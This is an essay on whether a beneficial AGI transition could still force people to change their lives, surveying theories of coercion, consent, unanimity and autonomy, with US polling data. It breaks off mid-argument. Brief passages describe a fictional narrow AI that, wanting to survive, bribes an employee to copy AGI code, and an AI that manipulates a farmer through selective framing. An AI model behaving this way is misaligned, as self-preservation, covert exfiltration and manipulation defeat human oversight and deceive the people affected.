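# Whether a good transition to a world with AGI would still force people to change how they live

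## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, such as drafting contracts, designing turbines and running companies. The post-AGI transition is the period when economies, laws and daily life change because of AGI. Much of the writing about that transition concerns disasters, such as machines escaping human control or a permanent dictatorship. Even if no such disaster happens and AGI makes most people healthier and richer, some people might still have to change how they live against their will. Writers disagree about whether that would happen, and about whether a future in which it did could still be good.

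People disagree partly because "catastrophe", "compulsion" and "consent" each have competing definitions. A person can decide the argument by choosing a definition without noticing.

### Catastrophe

Writers on humanity's long-run future reserve the word "catastrophe" for events far worse than the floods and bank failures it can describe in ordinary speech. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the idea of existential risk, counts a risk as existential only if it is both global and terminal. A terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them permanently, so that they can't live the life they aspire to. His examples of terminal outcomes include death or life in prison for one person, and permanent enslavement for a whole people.

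In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or the survival of civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces the definition behind this list, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". People go on living in two of Ord's three cases, and in Bostrom's examples of prison and slavery, so on both accounts a catastrophe can happen even if humanity survives. This leaves open whether loss of choice could be a catastrophe by itself.

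Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what "existential catastrophe" means. One question Greaves raises is whether to judge *ex post*, by how things turned out, or *ex ante*, by how the prospects looked at the time. The choice matters for compulsion, because a worldwide ban on some technology might seem, on the day it passes, to close off options permanently, but turn out a century later to have caused no loss.

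Catastrophe here means human extinction, or a loss of humanity's prospects so large and lasting that we could never recover from it. A transition that put every small farm in Europe out of business would be far from a catastrophe in this sense, however hard it was on the farmers. Showing that an outcome is not a catastrophe therefore does little to show that it is good.

### Compulsion

Compulsion means making people change how they live against their will, either by a command with force behind it or by taking away every acceptable alternative. Philosophers dispute whether taking away alternatives is enough. Their dispute mostly goes on under the name of coercion, and it has a fairly short history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, earlier thinkers from Aquinas to Kant had in mind, roughly, the power of rulers and other forceful people to impose their will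 through violence or the fear of punishment, and few of them stopped to analyse the concept. Robert Nozick did so in an article of 1969. Somewhat simplified, his analysis is that one person, P, coerces another, Q, if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing some act A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
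4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for holding back is to make that consequence less likely.

The list leaves out some things that most people would include. On this analysis, bailiffs who carry a woman out of her house do not coerce her, because they bypass her choice. A threat that she defies is only attempted coercion. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does count what the bailiffs do as coercion. It distinguishes physical coercion, which uses force on the body, from volitional coercion, which usually uses threats. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) objects to the tradition, begun by Nozick, that treats coercion as pressure on the will by means of threats. It emphasizes the coercer's power to enforce a decision by using or threatening force.

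Nozick's third condition also fits some offers. A travel agent attaches a consequence to what his customer does, since she gets no holiday unless she pays, yet nobody thinks he coerces her. The usual explanation is that a threat would leave its recipient worse off than some baseline, and an offer would not. The test takes whichever of the proposed outcomes the recipient likes less and compares it with how things would normally go. The robber's victim gets hurt if she keeps her purse, which would not normally happen, so the robber is making a threat. The customer who keeps her money gets no holiday, but she had none before she walked in, so the travel agent is making an offer.

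"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick described a case in which the two differ. A slave owner beats his slave every day, and one day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusing brings only the usual beating, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody ought to beat the slave at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

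That gives the right answer about the slave, but the rule is awkward. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. But if they always mattered, an employer who says he will fire anyone who does no work would be coercing his staff, since they would no doubt prefer to be paid without working. Alan Wertheimer dropped preferences and made the test a moral one. On his account, a proposal is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to accept it and refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be, which often means that someone would violate her rights.

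On moralised accounts like Wertheimer's, coercion must be illegitimate. But a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman properly, which is close to a contradiction on that definition. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moralised accounts press this example, while their opponents point to an employer: "sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" does not, and the obvious difference is moral. The non-moralised usage is more practical for asking whether compulsion could be acceptable, because a definition on which all compulsion is wrong settles the question before anyone has looked at a case.

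### Commands, pressure and consent

A command is an order or prohibition backed by a penalty. Pressure without command is change that nobody ordered but that people must make because their old options are gone. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce, not mere circumstances. Prices are a hard case because people set them. An ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), presents the philosopher Harry Frankfurt as holding that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but makes them a poorer offer, not a threat. Nozick went further and held that people who act within their rights do not coerce, a claim that David Zimmerman took up in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981).

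Zimmerman thought some offers are coercive. In one example, a destitute man on an island accepts work for very low pay from an employer who has been stopping anyone from building a boat that would take him off the island. Zimmerman argued that we should compare the man's position under the offer with his position if the employer had not interfered. One can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that the employer coerces the man by blocking the boat and merely exploits that coercion by offering the job. On either view, someone who looked only at the wage would miss what the employer did wrong.

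Consent is valid when a person understands what she is agreeing to, decides freely, is competent to decide, and could have refused. Hobbes thought that covenants extorted by fear were binding. Modern law and medical ethics disagree, but they do not hold that every threat invalidates an agreement. If someone signs a contract because a neighbour threatened to break her window, it may still bind her if she had another way out, such as suing him for the glass. Kiener reports that some theorists have given up on a single concept of coercion for this reason, and distinguish at least the kind that wrongfully interferes with a person from the kind that invalidates her consent. Consent can also be invalid without coercion, as when someone signs because of a lie.

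### The two positions

On one view, a good future preserves each person's freedom to choose how to live. Under the strictest version, universal voluntary consent, a change is acceptable only if everyone it affects freely agrees to it. The view draws on a long liberal tradition that includes John Stuart Mill, who held that people may interfere with someone's liberty only to protect themselves or others, never merely because it would make that person happier or because they think it wise. AGI arguably strengthens the case for this view. Poor societies could say they lacked the means to let people opt out, but a society with vast wealth and machine labour would find that harder to claim.

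The opposing view is that a good future may still force some people to change. People can hold this view and still dislike compulsion or consider it harmful. They can point out that every existing society uses it. States punish violence, and parents don't wait for a toddler's agreement. Kant defended such force on the ground that it can hinder a hindrance to freedom. A constable who stops a kidnapper, for example, restricts the kidnapper's liberty to secure the victim's. Mill's principle also allows this, because it makes an exception for protecting others. A follower of Mill could therefore take either side, depending on how much power to harm others AGI gives private actors.

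How far apart the two camps are depends on what "intact" means. If it means only that nobody issues commands beyond those needed to prevent harm, the first view is demanding but still ordinary liberalism. If it means that nobody's present way of life may become impossible, probably no decade since the invention of the steam engine has met that standard.

People often combine the prediction that some people will have to change against their will with the judgement that this would be acceptable, but the two need separate evidence. Facts about markets, weapons and governments could confirm or refute the prediction, but no forecast can establish the judgement. One person may accept the prediction and conclude that the transition will wrong a great many people, while another may think compulsion acceptable in principle and expect a rich world to need hardly any.

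### The farmer who wants nothing to change

The table covers four things that might happen to a dairy farmer who, some years into the transition, wants to go on living exactly as she does. It shows whether each counts as coercion under three accounts of coercion, and whether it counts as compulsion under the broad definition, which includes the loss of every acceptable alternative.

| What happens | Nozick | Wertheimer | Anderson | Broad definition |
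|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state orders her to move | Yes, if she goes to escape the penalty | Only if the order wrongs her | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap competitors and rising rents price her out | No | No, unless someone violates her rights | No | Yes, if nothing acceptable remains |
| A law forbids her one dangerous machine | Yes, if she wanted it and the penalty deters her | No, if the ban is just | Yes | Yes |
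| A very persuasive AI talks her into leaving | No | No | No | No |

Some definitions of coercion exclude even an order to move. Suppose the state wants a woman's land for a power line, pays a fair price and has every right to buy. On Wertheimer's account, a fine for refusing would leave her no worse off than she ought to be, so the state would not be coercing her, though she would probably disagree. If she refuses to leave and officers carry her out, Nozick's conditions for coercion aren't met either, because she never gave in. Any definition meant to cover forced change in people's lives has to include her case, which favours Anderson's approach, or at least Kiener's category of physical coercion.

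When the farmer leaves because milk from automated farms sells below her costs, no one has demanded anything of her. In Frankfurt's sense, the landlord who raises her rent is making her a worse offer, and the feed merchant who closes is making her none. But if one company buys all the milk in the county and keeps rival buyers out, its low price becomes coercive on Zimmerman's account. Joan McGregor would call it coercive even if the company did not keep rivals out, provided that the farmer depends on the company and that it takes advantage of its influence over whether some serious evil befalls her. Serena Olsaretti has argued that markets might undermine the voluntariness of what people do, much as threats do, while preserving their freedom. If the farmer has nowhere tolerable to go, the best description of her position seems to be that nobody coerced her but she did not leave voluntarily.

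Suppose a law bans a desktop device that a farmer could use to make vaccines for her herd, but that could also make a human plague. She keeps her cows, her house and her working day. Under Nozick's analysis, whether the law coerces someone depends on their psychology, so it coerces her but not a neighbour who never wanted the device. Anderson can call the law coercive even where it is hard to identify a particular act it changed. Almost everyone in this debate would count the ban as a command, and many would welcome it, so the presence of compulsion is a poor guide to how bad a future is.

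The AI that talks the farmer into leaving uses neither force nor threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that emotional manipulation and wheedling are not coercion, and Kiener also distinguishes persuasion and manipulation from coercion. But one writer he cites argues that mirrors fitted in shopping trolleys to make shoppers conscious of their weight can shame obese people enough to be coercive. By that argument, an AI that shamed the farmer into leaving might be coercive too. The AI might instead persuade her without shame, talking with her every evening through the winter and skilfully choosing which of her worries to return to and which to leave alone, until by spring she has sold the herd. She consented if what it told her was true and complete enough and she could have said no, but her consent is doubtful if it selected which facts she heard, even though she thinks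 that selling was her own idea.

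## Whether everyone's consent can be the test

The simplest way to avoid forcing anyone to change would be to ask everyone first and treat any refusal as final. Small matters already work this way. Two neighbours, for example, can swap fields only if both sign. Universal voluntary consent would apply the same rule to the whole transition, and the first difficulty is how many people would have to agree.

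### Eight thousand refusals

Suppose only one person in a million objects to a change that would affect everyone. That is far closer to unanimity than free elections get, but in a world of about 8 billion people, about 8,000 would still object, so the change would fail the test.

If each of N people independently refuses with probability p, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). If p is one in a million, a town of 10,000 has a 99% chance of unanimous consent. A country of 70 million would have about 70 refusers on average, and the chance of having none is practically zero. An even chance of unanimity worldwide would require p to be about one in 11.5 billion. In practice, families and congregations tend to refuse together, which makes unanimity somewhat more likely than the formula implies, but with p at one in a million, the expected number of refusers worldwide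 is still 8,000.

A defender of the standard can reply that the change need not reach those 8,000, because a rich world could perhaps give them enclaves where they live as before. That may work for household robots, but it can't work for a ban on machines that could make a plague, because anyone who wanted to make one could reject the ban and be exempt.

A unanimity rule also needs a default for when people disagree, and the default is usually to leave things as they are, which nobody consented to either. A man dying of a disease that an AGI might cure never agreed to go without the cure, yet under this rule one stranger's refusal could keep it from him. If leaving things as they are also requires everyone's consent, every option fails and the test gives no guidance.

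One can answer that leaving people alone, unlike doing something to them, needs no permission. That is plausible when things would stay as they are without enforcement. But keeping AGI out of the world permanently would probably take inspectors, fines and police, and the people who wanted to build it would be subject to a ban they had not accepted.

### Sen's two readers

Unanimity has a problem even with two people. The economist Amartya Sen described it in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using the example of a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude could read the book, the lewd man could read it, or nobody could.

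1. The prude likes "nobody reads it" best. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it.
2. The lewd man likes "the prude reads it" best, because he thinks it would do the prude good. He would next choose to read it himself, and he likes "nobody reads it" least.
3. What the prude reads is his own business. Between "the prude reads it" and "nobody reads it", his preference should settle the matter, so "nobody reads it" wins.
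4. What the lewd man reads is his own business too. Between "the lewd man reads it" and "nobody reads it", his reading it wins.
5. Both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it". If unanimous preferences count, the prude's reading it wins.
6. The prude's reading therefore beats the lewd man's reading, which beats nobody's reading, which beats the prude's reading. Whichever outcome society picks, one of the rules ranks another above it.

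Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. In his example of a prude and a lewd man, if each exercises his right to decide whether he reads a book, the lewd man reads it, though both would have preferred that the prude read it.

One proposed solution is a bargain in which the prude reads the book on condition that the lewd man does not. Allan Gibbard developed a version of this idea in 1974, in which people may give up their rights. Sen objected that someone would have to police the bargain by checking what each man was reading, which is an odd thing for a liberal to want. Nozick answered that rights fix certain features of the world rather than rank outcomes, and that collective choice applies only to what remains. This protects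 both men's rights, but it doesn't guarantee that people get what they unanimously prefer.

The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. Many people will care in the same way about how others use AGI. A mother may not want a machine to teach her son or anyone else's. Once people have preferences about each other's lives, the principle that each person decides about her own life can conflict with the principle that whatever everyone prefers should happen, even though the two sound like a single principle of consent.

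### What agreement costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people's agreement a group should require before it acts. They thought a member of the group faces two burdens. She can expect some loss from being overruled, which shrinks as the required number rises and disappears at unanimity. Reaching agreement also takes time and bargaining, and it takes more as the required number rises. The increase is steep near unanimity, because when every vote is indispensable, each voter can refuse to agree until she gets something in return.

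The table uses invented figures, in pounds per household, for a village of 100 households that often has to decide on shared works such as a harbour wall.

| Households that must agree | Expected loss from being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 75 | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| 90 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Of the four rules, requiring 75 votes is best here. In general, the best number is the one at which requiring one more vote would add as much to the burden of bargaining as it would subtract from the expected loss from being outvoted. That number need not be a bare majority, and it can differ between kinds of decision. AGI increases both the burden and the expected loss. Losing a vote about it might mean losing one's whole way of life, which favours a high threshold, but bargaining among billions of people would become hopeless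 long before everyone agreed.

Buchanan and Tullock still required unanimity for choosing the rules themselves, reasoning that someone who doesn't know which side of future votes she will be on might agree to be outvoted sometimes. This is less convincing for AGI, because many people already have a good idea which side they will be on. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He has little reason to give up his veto in the hope of being on the winning side.

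### Making losers whole

Economists often replace consent with a test of who gains and who loses. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This is close to requiring unanimous consent, but the dairy farmer from the earlier examples might be better off in a new job, even by her own standards, and still refuse to move because nobody asked her.

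Few large changes pass the Pareto test, which requires that nobody be left worse off. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. Suppose automated dairies bring consumers and owners gains worth £50 million a year and cost the existing farmers £30 million. The change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the winners could hand over £30 million and keep £20 million, but it would pass the Pareto test only if the winners actually paid the farmers the £30 million.

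Kaldor's own example was Britain's repeal of its tariffs on grain, a change that hurt landlords. He thought economists could say that repeal increased the country's wealth, but whether to compensate the landlords was a political question. Sen later objected that testing whether the winners could compensate the losers is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, the Pareto test already approves the change, and if they don't, the losers are still worse off.

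The refusers are a problem for the Kaldor–Hicks test too. We could measure the farmer's loss by the smallest sum she would accept for giving up her way of life. But if no sum would be enough, nobody can compensate her, and one such person is enough to make the change fail the test. We could instead measure what she would pay to keep her farm. That sum is always finite, but she can't pay more than she has, so the poorer she is, the less her loss counts. The test can therefore approve a change that reaches everyone only if it uses the second measure, which puts a finite value on things some people would not sell.

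### Consent by staying and consent by majority

Governments act without unanimous agreement, and philosophers have long tried to explain why people might still count as having consented. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who makes use of a country's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while there, even if he only lodges for a week or travels on the highway. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

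Hume argued that a poor peasant who stays in his country does not thereby consent to its government, because he has no real means of leaving. The peasant could at least imagine moving to another country, but a worldwide transition to AGI would leave people nowhere to go, so staying could not show that they accepted it.

In 1979, A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only under certain conditions. When a company's board chairman proposes moving the next meeting and asks for objections, silence means yes. The members know that he is asking for their agreement, they have time to object, and they can do so easily and without suffering much for it. Living in a country meets few of these conditions. Simmons concluded that most people have no general duty to obey a government just because it is their government, though they often have other good reasons to do what the law requires.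 For example, they should not assault anyone, because assault is wrong.

Michael Huemer, in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), added the condition that an action can signal agreement to an arrangement only if the person believes others would not impose the arrangement on her if she didn't take that action. If a householder will get the bill whether or not he lets the builders in, letting them in does not show that he agreed to pay. Likewise, if AGI will transform a lawyer's profession whether or not she uses it, her subscription to an AI service does not show that she agreed to the transformation.

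Locke also thought that once people have agreed to form a community, its majority may act for all of them. His practical reason was that illness and business would keep so many people away that unanimous consent would be next to impossible. Huemer doubts that numbers alone give anyone the right to use force. In one of his examples, a group goes out for drinks and everyone except you votes that you should pay for the whole table, but the vote doesn't entitle them to take your money by force.

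Defenders of democracy such as Thomas Christiano have a better argument than convenience. Christiano holds that when people must live under common rules but disagree about what they should be, a vote gives each person an equal say, and anyone who defies the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's. The drinkers did not need a common rule, since each could have paid for his own glass. A law about plague-making machines has to be a common rule, because everyone the plague could reach must live with whatever is decided. But Christiano's argument supports a vote among all the people a rule affects, which for AGI is probably everyone in the world, whereas existing majorities are each within a single country.

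Some philosophers retreat further, to what people would agree to under better conditions, but such hypothetical consent is not consent that anyone has given.

### A consent rule for machines

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine a consent rule that binds AI systems. The paper is mostly stories about how AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and the rule appears in the one where the AI systems themselves intend to kill.

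In the story, companies begin selling AGI in late 2026, and a nervous public adopts a powerful taboo against autonomous AGIs doing anything that affects a person who hasn't consented to the effect in advance. An AGI may suggest actions that a human then approves and takes responsibility for, and it may act freely inside closed facilities that only consenting people enter. It may not operate robots in public or post on social media without a human in the loop. The taboo exempts narrow AI, which is superhuman at particular tasks, so narrow systems keep driving cars and choosing what people see online.

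A rule requiring consent would block many uses of AGI. An AGI could not use its own robots to sweep a public street, because passers-by have not agreed to encounter them. If it predicted a flood at three in the morning, it could not text a warning to the whole valley until someone woke up and approved the message. A doctor could still ask it about a patient who had agreed.

The rule would do much less for the dairy farmer. Companies in the story build AGI facilities and hire people who agree to take instructions from the AGI. Outside the facilities, these staff do work that robots would do if the rule allowed it, and many of them know this and find it demoralising. The AGI-run companies do better than those still run by people. If one of them sold milk, its employees would have consented to the arrangement, and the taboo, as people in the story apply it, would allow the company to undercut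 the farmer's prices without the farmer's consent.

Counting lower prices as an effect on the farmer would close the gap, but then an AGI could not advise any business with a competitor unless the competitor agreed. This broad reading of "affect" brings back the problem of the 8,000, because each person who refuses could stop nearly everything. The narrow reading avoids that but allows most of the pressure that would change people's lives.

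Even the staff's consent is open to question if few other employers remain. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 US adults, conducted in March 2026. Eighty percent said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 15% said they would be willing. If most jobs came with such a supervisor, many of the 80% would presumably take one anyway because they needed work, and their acceptance would be poor evidence of consent.

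The rule in the story eventually fails because it exempts narrow AI. A narrow AI that runs a social media feed comes to want to survive, and sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company. The employee, partly tempted and partly frightened, copies the AGI's code for it. This sequence of events is invented, so it doesn't show how likely such a failure is. But it points to a practical weakness in the rule, because someone must decide which systems count as AGI. Critch and Tsimerman call that line a judgement call, and in their story companies secretly pass AGI off as narrow AI.

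### Asking the public first

Campaigners who want consent before AGI or anything stronger arrives have mostly asked for less than everyone's consent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched the best-known demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

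The Statement does not define buy-in or specify whose is needed. It cannot mean unanimity, or the prohibition would never end. The most natural reading is a large and settled majority. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, that sets a high threshold for a decision that would seriously harm those who lose it. The prohibition would also be a command, binding on people who want to build superintelligence or benefit from it, but the Statement does not require similar public support to impose it.

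The institute released a survey along with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports online interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The survey defined "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all of them. Respondents read these definitions and rated lists of possible benefits and risks before saying how each technology should be developed.

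The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Those who said never were 30% of the whole sample. Another 16% favoured developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe.

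These figures make the refuser calculation's assumption of one refusal per million people look too low, since 17% is 170,000 per million. But they also suggest that majority support might be possible. About a third of respondents objected to superhuman AI only until it is confirmed safe. If all of them changed their minds once it was, they and the existing supporters would make up about half the sample, before counting the undecided, though the 30% who said never would still refuse.

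The campaign's summaries claim more than the survey found. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", so it counts people who were undecided and people content with normal business development. His colleague Anthony Aguirre says that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether this is OK, and that "We did", but they asked only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

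The institute also campaigns for the policy that the survey supports, and respondents read about risks as grave as extinction before answering the main question, which may have pushed some of them towards caution. It is harder to dismiss the whole result on these grounds, because other organisations have found similar unease with plainer questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace" and 2% for "too slowly" in a February 2026 survey. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Neither question was about whether anyone should build AGI at all.

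People's answers vary more when polls ask about stopping AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters, of whom 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. In a Politico poll the same month, covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 48% favoured pausing more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most Americans wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the United States had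 to compete with China.

These results are compatible, since a person can want AI used for cancer research and also want superintelligence banned. But they suggest that whoever writes the question used to decide whether the public has agreed would have a lot of influence over the answer.

Valid consent also requires understanding, and the Bryson Gillette survey included a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. Only 24% of respondents scored in the top band, and 72% of that group were against developing superhuman AI now or ever, compared with 49% in the lowest band. This gives no support to the idea that opposition comes mainly from ignorance, though it doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people warier, since the high scorers were also older and better educated. When the survey asked who should decide, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national regulators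 close behind. This suggests that many Americans would be willing to leave the decision to institutions they trust more than the companies.

### When people think it is coming anyway

Asking the public for permission makes sense only if the public can refuse. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that the heads of the two leading AGI companies have written as though refusal were impossible. The paper is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

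Altman places AI in a sequence after the Stone Age, farming and industry, and writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age". Barkett points out that a path suggests a destination that existed before anyone chose to go there. Altman sums up the research behind his company's products as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the investors and executives who chose to pay for it. Amodei argues that basic moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get humanity there sooner. On Barkett's reading, Altman's version makes opponents look out of date and Amodei's makes them look morally mistaken. Neither essay mentions the possibility of a slower pace or of putting different institutions in charge.

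Two essays are a small sample, and Amodei hedged his claim, writing that humanity was heading this way "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". A forecast can also be right even if it suits the forecaster. If several companies and governments are able to build AGI, one company's refusal may change little, and that company can say so honestly. That makes AGI hard to stop, but companies and governments still decide whether to build it. The Los Angeles Times reported that by October 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, which would be pointless if no one could control the pace.

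Barkett does not say whether readers believed the essays, but many people expect AGI to arrive. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 75% of adults expected expert-level AI to be developed, including many who thought it should not be developed under present conditions. Under Huemer's condition, people who expect the change to come whatever they do are not agreeing to it when they start using the products, even if nearly all of them eventually use them.

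## Whether compulsion is itself a catastrophe

If some people will refuse any change that reaches everyone, a transition to AGI must either stop when someone refuses or compel those who object. Compulsion might be one harm among many, like a lower income, that enough benefits could outweigh. Or it might be so bad that a future containing it would be a catastrophe, a loss that humanity could never make up for, however rich and healthy people were.

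### Choosing as part of a good life

John Stuart Mill gave the classic reasons for thinking compulsion very bad in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that individuality, by which he meant shaping one's life according to one's own character, is part of well-being and not only a means to it. He thought that people exercise judgement and self-control only when they make choices, and that these abilities, like muscles, weaken without use. He granted that others might guide a person along a good path and keep him out of harm, but asked what that person would then be worth as a human being.

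Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try court cases and say prayers, and thought it would still be a considerable loss to replace living men and women with them. He argued that what kind of people do things matters, as well as what gets done.

Mill also argued that nobody knows in advance which ways of life suit which people, so a society needs "experiments in living" to find out. If a government puts everyone on the same path, the experiments stop, and people who would have copied the successful ones lose out too. An AGI that could predict which life would suit each person would weaken this argument, but not the argument about unused abilities.

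Mill accepted some compulsion, however. He thought society could rightly make people give evidence in court and bear their share of the common defence, and he wanted the state to require parents to educate their children. He worried most about pressure that shapes a whole life, including pressure from public opinion.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Such a person needs adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz gave two examples of people without adequate options. A man falls into a pit where he has enough food to survive, but he can decide only trivial things, like whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every decision she makes is about staying alive and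 she can never think about anything else. Neither is autonomous, because autonomy requires choices that are important but not all about survival.

On Raz's account, people can lose a cherished option and remain autonomous. The dairy farmer who can no longer sell milk is still part author of her life if she can choose among several other decent options, though she may have lost what she cared about most. A man whose AGI gives him every comfort but settles every serious question for him is more like Raz's man in the pit, who has enough to eat but only trivial choices to make.

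Raz thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something worthwhile. He also thought its importance depended on the society people live in. In a modern society, where people are expected to pick their own jobs and spouses, someone who can't choose will find it hard to live well. But Raz did not claim that everyone who had an arranged marriage or an inherited trade lived badly. Anyone who thinks lost autonomy would be a catastrophe for all of humanity needs a stronger claim than his.

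### Rights, and people who are in the way

Robert Nozick's objection to compulsion applies on any account of what makes a life go well. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he treated rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of any goal. Suppose a mob will burn down a neighbourhood unless the police punish someone for a crime, and the police know that their only suspect is innocent. If rights are side constraints, the police may not punish him, even though doing so would minimise violations of rights. Nozick reasoned that people lead separate lives, so a benefit to the neighbourhood does not compensate the man who goes to prison for it.

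Nozick drew severe conclusions from this, including that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. But an act can violate someone's rights and still do little harm, as when someone steals a bicycle. Nozick also mostly avoided the question of whether people may break side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". His theory therefore gives a reason to think compulsion is wrong, but doesn't show that every case of it is a catastrophe.

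The risk is easier to see when whoever compels people is very powerful and cares about only one thing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the example of an AI, often nicknamed Clippy, that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, points out that a utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason to kill people. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so someone who cared only about the total amount would do better to turn their atoms into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Replacing pleasure with beauty or fun doesn't help, because existing people are unlikely to be the best arrangement of matter for producing those either.

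Carlsmith's alternative is an ethics of boundaries, in which each person has a sphere, such as her body and her property, that others may not enter merely because they could put it to better use. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who are unusual only in spending their money on making paperclips. He argues that a liberal should leave them alone even if she thinks paperclips are worthless. He accepts that people may cross a boundary to prevent harm and suffering, and notes that the usual justification is to stop someone from violating another boundary, as when the police enter a house to rescue an abused child.

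This argument concerns what follows from a theory when someone with enormous power applies it consistently. It has little bearing on a health inspector, who has limited power and cares about many things. But it is a good reason not to give an AGI a single measure of human welfare and the authority to enforce it, even if the measure seems humane.

Carlsmith's example also shows that a catastrophe can happen without compulsion. He supposes that the paperclip lovers become the most powerful group by fair means, leave everyone else secure and well supplied, and then turn nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips. Nobody has crossed a boundary, but Carlsmith would still call the result a catastrophic waste of potential.

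### A guardian for everybody

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, makes the most direct case that losing autonomy is an existential risk. He assumes that AGI acts in humanity's best interests, and argues as follows:

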